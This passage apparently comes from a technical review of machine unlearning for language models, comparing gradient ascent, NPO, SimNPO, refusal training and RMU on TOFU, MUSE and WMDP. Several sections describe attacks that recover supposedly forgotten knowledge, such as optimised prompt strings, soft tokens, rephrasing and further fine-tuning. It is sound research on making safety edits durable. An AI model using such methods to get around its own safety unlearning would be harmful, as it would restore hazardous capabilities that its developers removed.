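Both measures concern word-for-word continuation, so the experiment showed that gradient ascent can stop a model reciting a passage, but not whether the model still knew the facts in it. The ascent also made forgotten passages harder to extract than passages the model had never seen. In the largest model, extraction likelihood ended at 1.6% for forgotten passages, compared with an average of 5.5% for unseen ones, and a value that low may reveal that the passages were removed.

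### Protecting the rest of the model

The usual repairs are two forms of the retain loss. Gradient difference, which Bo Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds the ordinary training loss, so the model unlearns one set while it continues to learn the other. The alternative is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

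$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Here $P(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives to $v$ as the next token, and $Q(v)$ is the probability under the model being unlearned. If the two agree, the penalty is zero. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and another word 0.1, and unlearning changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. The penalty is then about 0.45. The training loss pushes the model to predict the exact text of the retain set, while the KL penalty keeps its predictions close to the original model's, including the original's mistakes and uncertainty.

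Neither repair creates a stopping point, because the forget term can still fall without limit. If the two terms have equal weight, cutting the old answer's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the forget term by 13.8, which would outweigh any smaller rise in the retain loss. Ren and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues that scales the gradients of the two terms to the same length before combining them, so that the forget term cannot dominate merely because its gradient is larger.

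A different repair narrows what the model unlearns. Ren and colleagues give the example "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". Only a few of these tokens carry the fact, but plain gradient ascent also pushes down "The author of" and "was born in", which the model needs for countless other sentences. Researchers have tried several ways of choosing better targets:

- Barbulescu and Triantafillou select whole samples, and in each round unlearn only those that the model has memorised most.
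- Wang and colleagues select spans of low-probability tokens, on the theory that these are more likely to be sensitive.
- Feng and colleagues train a detector to score every token and apply gradient ascent only to the highest scorers.

The second approach may work less well when a model has memorised a passage closely, because the sensitive tokens are then highly probable too.

The harm from lowering the probability of ordinary words may also explain Chang and Lee's finding, which Ren and colleagues discuss, that unlearning does less damage when the retain set contains sentences built like those in the forget set. A phrase such as "Who is the author of" then appears in both terms of the loss, and the retain term repairs some of the damage. TOFU's retain set has this advantage because it shares a template with the forget set.

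### The TOFU baselines

Even with that advantage, gradient ascent did badly on TOFU. Maini and colleagues tested it in three versions, which were gradient ascent alone, with a training loss on the retain set, and with a KL penalty. Their fourth baseline trained the model to answer "I don't know". They ran each method for five passes through the forget set, sampling one retain example for every forget example.

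On the smallest task, forgetting two authors, utility and forget quality both barely changed. Forget quality, a p-value that should exceed 0.05, never rose above 0.01 for Llama-2-7B and stayed below 0.001 for Phi-1.5. Doubling the number of passes did not bring any method above 0.05. On the larger tasks, some models reached a high forget quality but became unusable. Some produced gibberish after two passes. When Maini and colleagues asked a Llama model they had unlearned with the KL penalty what was next for the invented author Raven Marais, it replied, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running".

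The number of updates may explain part of this pattern. With batches of 32 questions, five passes give about six updates on the smallest task, 31 on the middle one and 62 on the largest. That may be too few for the smallest task and too many for the other two. If so, a developer would have to find the right number for each request.

The retain set helped gradient difference outperform plain ascent, but training was unstable. Utility fell sharply as forgetting improved, then recovered as forgetting got worse. The damage was greatest to knowledge close to what the model was meant to forget. When Llama forgot ten invented authors by gradient difference, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated quickly, its answers about real authors less so, and its general knowledge hardly at all.

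These results look much worse than those of Jang and colleagues, who tested whether a model had stopped reciting a passage. But TOFU's standard is harder to meet, because the model must resemble a retrained one.

### What replaced plain ascent

Later methods mostly put some limit on the forget term. NPO, the main preference-style method, weakens the push as the old answer becomes less likely. Cha and colleagues' inverted hinge loss, which Ren and colleagues also describe, removes the logarithm altogether:

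$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p(y_t) - \max_{v \neq y_t} p(v).$$

Here $y_t$ is the old token, and the last term is the probability of the most likely other token. If the old token has a probability of 0.9 and the other token 0.05, the loss is 1.85. If these probabilities change to 0.05 and 0.6, the loss is 0.45. The loss cannot fall below zero, and it trains the model to prefer a plausible alternative.

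Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, instead trained the model to spread its prediction evenly over its whole vocabulary on forget-set text, as a network with random weights would. The loss reaches zero when the spread is perfectly even. They compared this "maximum entropy" method with gradient ascent by making Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people about whom it already had good knowledge.

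| Method | Utility on other people | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training loss | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| NPO with retain training loss | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy with retain training loss | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

Higher is better in every column. Even with a retain set, gradient ascent removed most of the model's ability to answer short factual questions of any kind. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA scores fell because its questions have the same short format as the forget set. Maximum entropy is their own method, so the comparison needs some caution, but the gap is very large.

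NPO did no better than gradient ascent here, which suggests that it has not simply replaced gradient ascent. *GRU* (2025), which presents an add-on for reducing the conflict between forgetting and retention, found that NPO-based methods generally performed best and recommended them as the default. On the 5% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, however, it found that plain gradient ascent and a weighted version tended to be more suitable. By November 2026, *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) was comparing its own method with five families of baselines, including methods that use uniform targets, like Yuan and colleagues', and methods that correct the model's output scores.

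### Three verdicts

Liu and colleagues judge gradient ascent prone to collapse, and Ren and colleagues cite them as finding that it is highly sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The TOFU results and the experiment on real people support this judgement.

Li, Geng and colleagues rate the method low on utility and high on robustness. The low utility rating fits the same evidence, but the high robustness rating is harder to reconcile with attacks that Ren and colleagues report. In one of them, H. Yuan, Jin and colleagues added optimised strings of tokens to prompts and recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Both ratings may hold in extreme cases, since a model that answers everything with gibberish will not leak much under attack, but that sort of robustness is of little use to a developer.

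Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent as removal-intended, meaning that its inventors wanted it to erase knowledge, but argue that it actually suppresses knowledge by teaching the model to recognise forget-set material and behave as if it knew nothing about it. They point out that no theory guarantees removal and no direct experiment has shown it. Their evidence for suppression comes mainly from three findings about the internals and behaviour of unlearned models.

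### A separate cluster for forgotten text

The first finding comes from Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, which shares three authors with the survey. They divided TOFU into questions to forget, questions to keep and questions the model never saw. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and Mistral on the first two groups, they used gradient difference or NPO to make the models unlearn the first. They then projected the models' internal representations of all three groups onto two dimensions and plotted them.

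Before unlearning, the three groups overlapped. Afterwards, the forget-set questions lay far from the others, while the retained and unseen questions stayed close together. Clearer separation seemed to go with better forgetting. Of the four combinations of model and method, Mistral with gradient difference had the clearest separation and gave the fewest correct answers, while Llama with NPO had the weakest separation and gave the most.

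The experiment is useful because it includes unseen questions, which a retrained model should treat the same way as the forgotten ones. The unlearned models treated them differently, which is good evidence that they differ from retrained models. But four combinations are too few to establish the link with performance, and the experiment did not include plain gradient ascent. Gradient difference trains a model to treat the forget and retain sets differently, so some of the separation may come from the retain term.

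The finding also doesn't show that the facts are still in the model. Unlearning repeatedly exposes the model to the forget set, which could train it to recognise an author's name even while removing where the author was born.

Scores on ordinary questions support the same conclusion without examining the model's internals. Yuan and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model trained without TOFU's forget set still scored 0.41 on ROUGE, because it made up plausible replies that shared many words with the true ones. In experiments by Ren, Dai and colleagues, Llama 3.1 scored 0.005 after gradient difference and about 0.2 after NPO. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but a model that scores far below one that never saw the forget set has learned to avoid certain replies.

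Ren, Dai and colleagues also showed that a low score doesn't prove that knowledge has been removed. They built GRUN, a small add-on that uses a gate to detect forget-set material and then alters the model's representations. The original weights stay frozen, so they still contain all the knowledge. With GRUN in place, Llama's score on ten forgotten authors fell to 0.002, slightly lower than after gradient difference.

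### Harmless answers that a forgotten question spoils

For the second finding, Ren, Dai and colleagues joined a harmless question to a forget-set question, as in "Where is Eiffel Tower? And who is the author of Watermelon on the Moon?" The unlearned models answered harmless questions well alone, but less well when they were joined to forget-set questions. The representation of the combined prompt also moved into the region that forgotten questions occupied. The researchers concluded that forget-set text acts as a signal for the model to suppress its answer.

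Ren and colleagues trace this idea to the joined TOFU questions of Thaker and colleagues. That experiment supports a claim about gradient ascent less strongly than the survey suggests. Joining the questions mainly hurt gradient difference and NPO, two methods that suppress answers by design, and hardly changed gradient ascent's already lower score. The evidence for a signal therefore concerns those two methods, and plain gradient ascent may damage the model's answers whether or not a forgotten question is present.

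Testing a retrained model on the same double questions would also help, because any model may answer a double question less completely than a single one. The comparison would show how much of the decline comes from unlearning. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that Lizzo and Heck describe, makes the effect easier to study. It combines forget questions with unrelated retain questions and also inserts forget-related terms into harmless questions.

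Even a clear effect would not show whether gradient ascent removes knowledge. Ren and colleagues observe that the gradient ascent loss in effect trains the model to make more errors whenever forget-set text is in the prompt. A model could learn to do this whether or not it still stored the facts. The spoiled answers do show how unlearning harms utility, and they are consistent with the suppression account.

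### Knowledge that returns with restored activations

The third finding bears most directly on storage. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, start from a common account of how these networks hold facts. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP, which works somewhat like a memory. The MLP's output is

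$$\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{m}\,W_V, \qquad \mathbf{m} = f(W_K\,\mathbf{x}).$$

The rows of $W_V$ are value vectors, which on this account contain the facts. The coefficients $\mathbf{m}$ depend on the input $\mathbf{x}$ and determine how much weight each vector gets. Unlearning might change the facts, the coefficients that retrieve them, or the attention that passes them on.

Hong and colleagues used gradient difference and DPO, a preference-based method, to make LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each forget ten well-known concepts. They then put back one ingredient at a time from the original model, five layers at once, and asked ten questions about each concept. Their recovery score is

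$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoration}}{\text{error before restoration}},$$

where the error is the distance between the altered model's output scores and the original's. A score of 1 means that the original behaviour has returned completely.

| What they restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention, in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 to above 0.4 |
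| Coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or higher |
| Coefficients and attention together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning changes how the model retrieves stored facts without changing the facts themselves. They also found that answers to unrelated questions changed along with answers to the targeted ones, as one might expect if unlearning disrupts retrieval in general.

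The result for value vectors is weak evidence by itself. Restoring them might have no effect because they never changed, or because the altered coefficients still fail to use them. The combined restoration is more informative because the model came close to its original answers with the value vectors it had after unlearning, so those vectors must have remained usable.

However, the coefficients and attention states came from the original model, which had learned the answers. Restoring them just before the output may supply a nearly finished answer. A model that had never learned about the concept might also produce the right words if given the same coefficients and states, because its value vectors for common words could be much the same. Hong and colleagues did not report this test on a retrained model, which would have been very expensive because the knowledge came from pretraining. Their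 experiment shows that the unlearned model still has the parts it needs to express the fact, but not that it still stores the fact.

### Audits that supply the answer

The same difficulty affects one of the most powerful attacks on unlearned models, which uses soft tokens. A soft token is a list of numbers that an attacker inserts into the input where the embedding of a real word would go. The attacker can adjust these numbers freely because they don't have to match any word. Schwinn and colleagues optimised soft tokens until the model correctly answered a forgotten question, and Ren and colleagues report that this worked better than attacks that use real tokens.

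The attacker can optimise the input only by already knowing the answer. Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) report in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that their attack drew the "forgotten" information out of unlearned models, fine-tuned models that had never unlearned it, and base models that had never been fine-tuned on it. A single soft token could even make a model produce 150 random characters it could not have memorised, because the attack had put the text into the model's input in another form. They tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a common size in unlearning research.

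Ren and colleagues accept this objection and describe such results as false positives. The objection rules out one kind of evidence for suppression, but other kinds remain. Chen and colleagues themselves note that simple rephrasing defeats many unlearning methods, as does further training on unrelated data. Ren and colleagues also report a finding by Schwarzschild and colleagues that the objection does not easily explain. A model unlearned with gradient ascent on TOFU usually invented an answer to a full forget-set question, but could answer correctly when given only part of the question. A shortened question contains less information than the original, so the answer must have come from the model.

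Stronger probes need a comparison with a model that never learned the material. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes one. Like Hong and colleagues, it transfers internal states between models to measure how much forgotten knowledge can be recovered, but it uses three models: one trained on all the data, one trained only on the retain set and one unlearned. It measures the result on the tokens that name the forgotten fact, and supplies the whole correct text as input so that differences in wording do not affect the score.

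## Preference-style methods

Gradient ascent keeps lowering an answer's probability even when it is already close to zero. Preference-style methods try to fix this by adapting a technique that developers use to make chatbots helpful, in which people compare two replies to a prompt and the model learns to favour the better one. Unlearning treats the answer to be forgotten as the worse reply. Li, Geng and colleagues rate these methods high for utility and efficiency, and medium for robustness. The utility rating fits the early results on TOFU much better than later results on other benchmarks.

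### From two answers to one

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

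$\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was before training, or the dispreferred answer less likely. $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to these changes.

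To unlearn with DPO, a developer uses the forget-set answer as $y_l$ and a refusal such as "I don't know" as $y_w$. A simpler form of refusal training uses the ordinary loss to train the model on the refusal alone. NPO uses only the forget-set answer and trains the model to avoid it.

| Method | Answer to encourage | Answer to discourage | Uses a reference model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning | "I don't know" | None | No |
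| DPO with refusals | "I don't know" | The old answer | Yes |
| NPO | None | The old answer | Yes |
| SimNPO | None | The old answer | No |

The surveys disagree about which form of refusal training Maini and colleagues tried on TOFU. Li, Geng and colleagues credit them with the first use of DPO for unlearning, whereas Liu and colleagues write that Maini's group used refusals only as positive examples. *Negative Preference Optimization*, which tested both forms, supports Liu and colleagues' account. The difference matters because, unlike DPO, fine-tuning on refusals does not directly train the model against the old answer.

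### How the push fades

Let $r = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the old answer's probability now, divided by its original probability. The NPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

and its gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

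In plain gradient ascent the weight is always 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's weight starts at 1 and then shrinks.

| $r$ | $r^{0.1}$ | Weight | Loss for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.32 | 0.48 | 5.5 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a moderate drop in each token's probability can make the answer far less likely. A 20-token answer falls to $10^{-10}$ of its original probability when each token becomes about a third as likely as before. At that point, the push to lower the answer's probability is less than a fifth of its original strength.

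NPO's loss also cannot fall below zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) claims that this loss grows without bound, like gradient ascent's, once the answer becomes improbable. The formula printed with that claim implies the opposite, since $\log(1+r^\beta)$ approaches zero as $r$ does.

The floor disappears if $\beta$ is too small. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any fixed $r$, so the weight stays at 1 however unlikely the answer becomes. The loss behaves in the same way. For small $\beta$, $r^\beta$ is about $1+\beta\log r$, which gives

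$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r.$$

The first term is a constant, and $\log r$ is the gradient ascent loss minus another constant. NPO with a very small $\beta$ is therefore gradient ascent.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced NPO, Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin and colleagues also proved that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Their proof is for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts inputs into two classes. Under gradient ascent, the distance between the model's scores on the forget set and their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling of the steps adds only a roughly constant amount.

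The theorem shows that NPO delays collapse but not that NPO prevents it, because a logarithm still grows without limit. It involves no retain set and doesn't show that the model ever resembles a retrained one. It also assumes that the forget-set examples are nearly unrelated to one another, whereas TOFU's questions all follow similar patterns. Li, Geng and colleagues report the result without mentioning that it applies to logistic regression, so it looks like a guarantee for language models.

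### The first results on TOFU

Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning of TOFU authors on Llama-2-7B-chat, making ten passes through each forget set and averaging results over five random seeds. When they removed 1% of the authors, three versions of NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality, and some older methods also passed the 0.05 threshold. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility.

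The methods were compared at the point where each had its highest forget quality, which probably helped gradient ascent more than NPO. On the 1% task, gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then declined sharply, while NPO levelled off and stayed there.

Surprisingly, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 on the 10% task improved forget quality as well as utility, although a weight of 5 reduced forget quality again. The researchers suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the fact in it. A retrained model also tends to give a fluent answer with the wrong name.

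They then tried much larger forget sets. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was only about 0.001 until they raised the retain weight to 5. With a weight of 12, it passed even at 90%, or 180 of the 200 authors. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both tuned runs. However, they measured forget quality only on questions from the standard 10% forget set, so they didn't test most of the material the model was supposed to forget.

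Still, this was a clear advance in April 2024, when every earlier method they tried failed at 10%.

### SimNPO and the problem with a reference model

Six months later, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), co-written by three of NPO's four inventors, argued that NPO's reference model was a weakness. NPO rewards the model for moving away from its original predictions, regardless of how well it had memorised each answer, so some of the training can go to answers that are already easy to forget.

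Answer length makes this worse because the gradient of an answer's log-probability sums contributions from all its tokens, so at the start a long answer gets a much larger gradient than a short one. On the 5% TOFU task, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. The fading weight also does little to limit early updates. Every answer starts with $r=1$, so the first updates are almost the same as gradient ascent, and Fan and colleagues found that utility fell most steeply in this period.

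Their replacement, SimNPO (simple NPO), removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$ in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

The margin $\gamma$ is normally zero. If $\bar p$ is the average probability of the answer's tokens (a geometric mean), the weight becomes

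$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 2.5$, which is within the range Fan and colleagues searched, the second factor is 0.87 when $\bar p$ is 0.9, 0.30 when it is 0.5 and 0.006 when it is 0.1. The strength of the update now depends on how likely the model currently is to give the answer, and long answers no longer get a stronger update.

Fan and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU, with a retain loss for both NPO and SimNPO.

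| Method | Forget quality, 5% task | Utility, 5% task | Forget quality, 10% task | Utility, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Below $10^{-8}$ | 0.00 | Below $10^{-13}$ | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Below $10^{-8}$ | 0.56 | Below $10^{-13}$ | 0.54 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | Below $10^{-8}$ | 0.57 | Below $10^{-13}$ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

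On the 5% task, NPO's ROUGE score for the invented authors whom the model was supposed to remember fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Its combined utility score fell only from the original model's 0.62 to 0.57, because small gains elsewhere, such as in the probability of correct answers about real authors, almost cancelled out the loss. SimNPO did only slightly better on the invented authors, with a ROUGE score of 0.54.

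Refusal fine-tuning failed the forget quality test for a different reason. The truth ratio compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers, and a model can learn to say "I don't know" without changing which is higher. Models trained to refuse also tend to refuse questions outside the forget set. Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with refusals, with or without DPO, sometimes answered "I don't know" when asked common-sense questions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the usual retain losses could not prevent this, and added another loss to preserve the model's original answers to retain-set questions.

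### News articles and hazardous science

Fan and colleagues also tested NPO and SimNPO on the news half of MUSE and the biology questions in WMDP, where the results were much less favourable.

| Measure, % | Original | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE: word-for-word recall of forgotten news | 58.3 | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 | – |
| MUSE: questions about forgotten news | 62.9 | 33.3 | 56.9 | 44.8 | – |
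| MUSE: questions about retained news | 54.3 | 53.8 | 37.6 | 39.7 | – |
| WMDP: biology accuracy | 65 | – | 26 | 26 | 32 |
| WMDP: general knowledge (MMLU) | 59 | – | 44 | 48 | 57 |

On MUSE, NPO almost stopped the model from reciting the news articles in the forget set, but the model kept most of its ability to answer questions about them. A model retrained without those articles scored much lower on the questions, though it could still continue some passages, perhaps because news prose is partly predictable. A test of recitation alone would have missed both the knowledge NPO left behind and the damage it did to the model's knowledge of other articles.

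On WMDP, NPO brought biology accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 15 points. RMU lowered it by only two. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU changing only three layers, while NPO and SimNPO change the entire model. They had to adapt NPO's code to WMDP themselves, so poor tuning might explain part of NPO's MMLU drop. But *Unlearners Can Lie* reports similar results, with MMLU falling from 58.5 to 43.7 for NPO, 49.5 for SimNPO and 57.5 for RMU.

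The low biology score is also hard to interpret. *Leak@k* (2025) describes an experiment that added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions. The model unlearned with NPO chose it 94.2% of the time, the model unlearned with RMU 62.5%, and the original model 12.4%. NPO had never trained the model to refuse. The experiment ranked the options by the probability of their text, so the refusal may have ranked first because it was the only option without biological terms. The result shows that the model avoids text containing those terms, which it could do whether or not it still had the knowledge.

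### Stray words and invented answers

The reply ending in "sierpina" in Liu and colleagues' survey came from a model unlearned with NPO. They present it as a harmless, irrelevant response, next to a WMDP example in which the model named the right organism before unlearning and a wrong one afterwards. The first reply may meet the privacy goal, since it no longer contains the author's name. But nothing would lead a retrained model to add a meaningless word, and an attentive user might guess that someone had altered the model.

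Other groups found similar faults. In samples from Fan and colleagues, NPO's answers contained stray German words. When asked about the jobs of Hina Ameen's parents, the model invented two and continued, "Unterscheidung [distinction] between different types of professionals can be challenging". SimNPO gave the same invented jobs without the extra sentence, but on another question both methods repeated the word "running" many times. *Leak@k* reports that NPO frequently produced gibberish on WMDP.

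Unlearning can also damage knowledge the model is meant to keep. Yuan and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO and a retain loss how many novels Yevgeny Grimkov, an author it was supposed to remember, had published. It answered five instead of nine, then listed titles and repeated two of them.

These selected examples don't show how often such answers occur. Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues printed fluent answers and found NPO's output much more readable than gradient ascent's. That comparison is probably fair, but gradient ascent is a very weak baseline. The examples do show that a lower bound on the loss doesn't guarantee normal language, because NPO never specifies what the model should say instead.

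### Later variants

Several later papers try to specify more precisely what should change. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) introduces a method that separates the unwanted words in an answer from the general ones and unlearns only the former. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticizes both main approaches, NPO because it has no defined scope and may be too weak to remove the unwanted knowledge, and refusal training because it gives users an "I don't know" without an explanation.

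*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), which applies unlearning to models that invent software packages, also criticizes the frozen reference model, noting that the comparison with it becomes stale after many passes through the data. SimNPO avoids this problem, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) was still testing it in August 2026. That paper describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective, but Fan and colleagues included a retain loss in their method. Two results for "SimNPO" may therefore come from different procedures, and a survey that combined them could misjudge how much utility the method preserves.

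*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* raises a more basic objection. Refusal training, DPO, NPO and SimNPO all impose a target that researchers chose by hand, and a retrained model would match it only by chance. Penalising only the exact forget-set answer can let paraphrases leak, while penalising a wider group of answers may suppress some that the retain set supports. If a retrained model would give that group a total probability of 30% and unlearning forces it down to 5%, the two models' predictions must differ by at least 25 percentage points. Neither better training nor a better loss function can remove this error unless the target also changes.

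### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers another way to set a target. The developer writes a reward, and the model learns to produce outputs that score well. Li, Geng and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both describe Quark and DeMem, and Qiu's group adds RULE:

- Quark collects outputs from the model, scores them for faults such as toxicity or repetition, and sorts them into groups by score. It then trains the model on the outputs with a token in each prompt that marks the group, and a penalty keeps the model close to the original.
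- DeMem rewards the model for continuing a memorised passage in words unlike the real ones, so that it learns to paraphrase.
- RULE rewards refusals on forget-set questions. It begins with a round of refusal training, and includes difficult questions close to the boundary between what to forget and what to keep.

Li, Geng and colleagues give reinforcement learning the same three ratings as preference optimization. But Quark changes a model's behaviour and DeMem reduces word-for-word recall, so neither was designed to remove facts, which is what NPO is used for in TOFU. The high efficiency rating is also questionable, because Qiu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as slow to converge and unstable. They do report evidence that it generalises better than ordinary fine-tuning to questions outside the training data.

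### What supports the ratings

The high utility rating for preference optimization fits the NPO paper, which Li, Geng and colleagues cite alongside the DPO and TOFU papers. But it conflicts with the results of Fan and colleagues, which appeared before the survey and showed the 15-point loss on MMLU and the weaker answers about retained news. Qiu and colleagues are more cautious, writing that simple methods of this kind, including NPO, often impair general ability because much of the forget set is unrelated to the target knowledge.

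Medium robustness is a reasonable guess for NPO, but Li, Geng and colleagues cite no attack on it in their account of the method, and Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues left adversarial prompts to future work. Later evidence is mixed. When Fan and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a fifth of the forgotten TOFU questions, forget quality declined faster for NPO than for SimNPO. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning recovered almost nothing more from two small GPT-2 models after NPO, though 71% of the target material was already recoverable from one of them.

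The efficiency rating is the easiest to defend because NPO needs about the same training as gradient ascent, plus the original model's probabilities for the forget-set answers, which a developer can calculate once and store. But a table of earlier studies by Liu and colleagues lists no efficiency measurements for NPO or Quark, so the rating seems to be based on how the methods work rather than on measured comparisons.

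## Representation misdirection and methods that change part of the network

Preference-style methods train on the model's answers and may change any weight in the network, whereas representation misdirection retrains only a few layers to disrupt what the model computes as it processes text. Localisation methods are meant to be more precise, finding the particular neurons or weights that hold a fact and changing only those. Some of the surveys described localisation as highly promising, but later experiments give little support for that view.

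### How RMU works

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Zephyr-7B) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. The lists after layer 7 are called layer 7's activations, and the later layers compute their results from these alone. Each list is a vector with a length and a direction, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes both.

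Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the method together with WMDP. It has five steps:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ fairly early in the network, such as layer 7 of Zephyr-7B's 32.
2. Draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescale the list to length 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{u}$, which stays fixed throughout training.
3. Run hazardous text through the model and push the activation of every token at layer $\ell$ towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where $c$ is a fixed scale.
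4. Run harmless text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and hold the two sets of activations close together.
5. Update only layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to the two terms of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2\right],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\|_2^2\right].$$

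$M(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the two texts in tokens. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. To remove knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, training alternates between updates on the two subjects. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, the forget term has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the activations equal $c\,\mathbf{u}$.

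The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Nathaniel Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, since the model could relearn the unwanted knowledge from similar text. They recognised the drawback, which is that RMU cannot separate hazardous virology from introductory virology when the retain set contains only general articles. This helps to explain why it removed too much virology, including introductory material.

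### Why the later layers fail

Nathaniel Li and colleagues suggested that RMU works because it makes the activations unusually large, and the later layers cannot process them. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller account. If training succeeded completely, layer 7 would output nearly the same vector for every token of a hazardous text, so the later layers could not distinguish the tokens. The model's next-token predictions should then be less certain.

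To test their explanation, Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP before and after RMU, and recorded the highest score the model gave to any token at each of 30 steps. These top scores were generally lower after RMU, which fits the explanation. Dang and colleagues admit that their mathematical argument is incomplete, because the later layers are too nonlinear to analyse fully.

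The same mechanism probably explains why using "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option lowered accuracy on harmless questions in the experiment by Thaker and colleagues. The term alone may scramble the activations the model needs for the rest of the question.

### RMU's results in 2024

Nathaniel Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and compared it with three older methods on the smallest.

| Model | Biology, % | Cybersecurity, % | MMLU, % | MT-Bench |
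|---|---|---|---|---|
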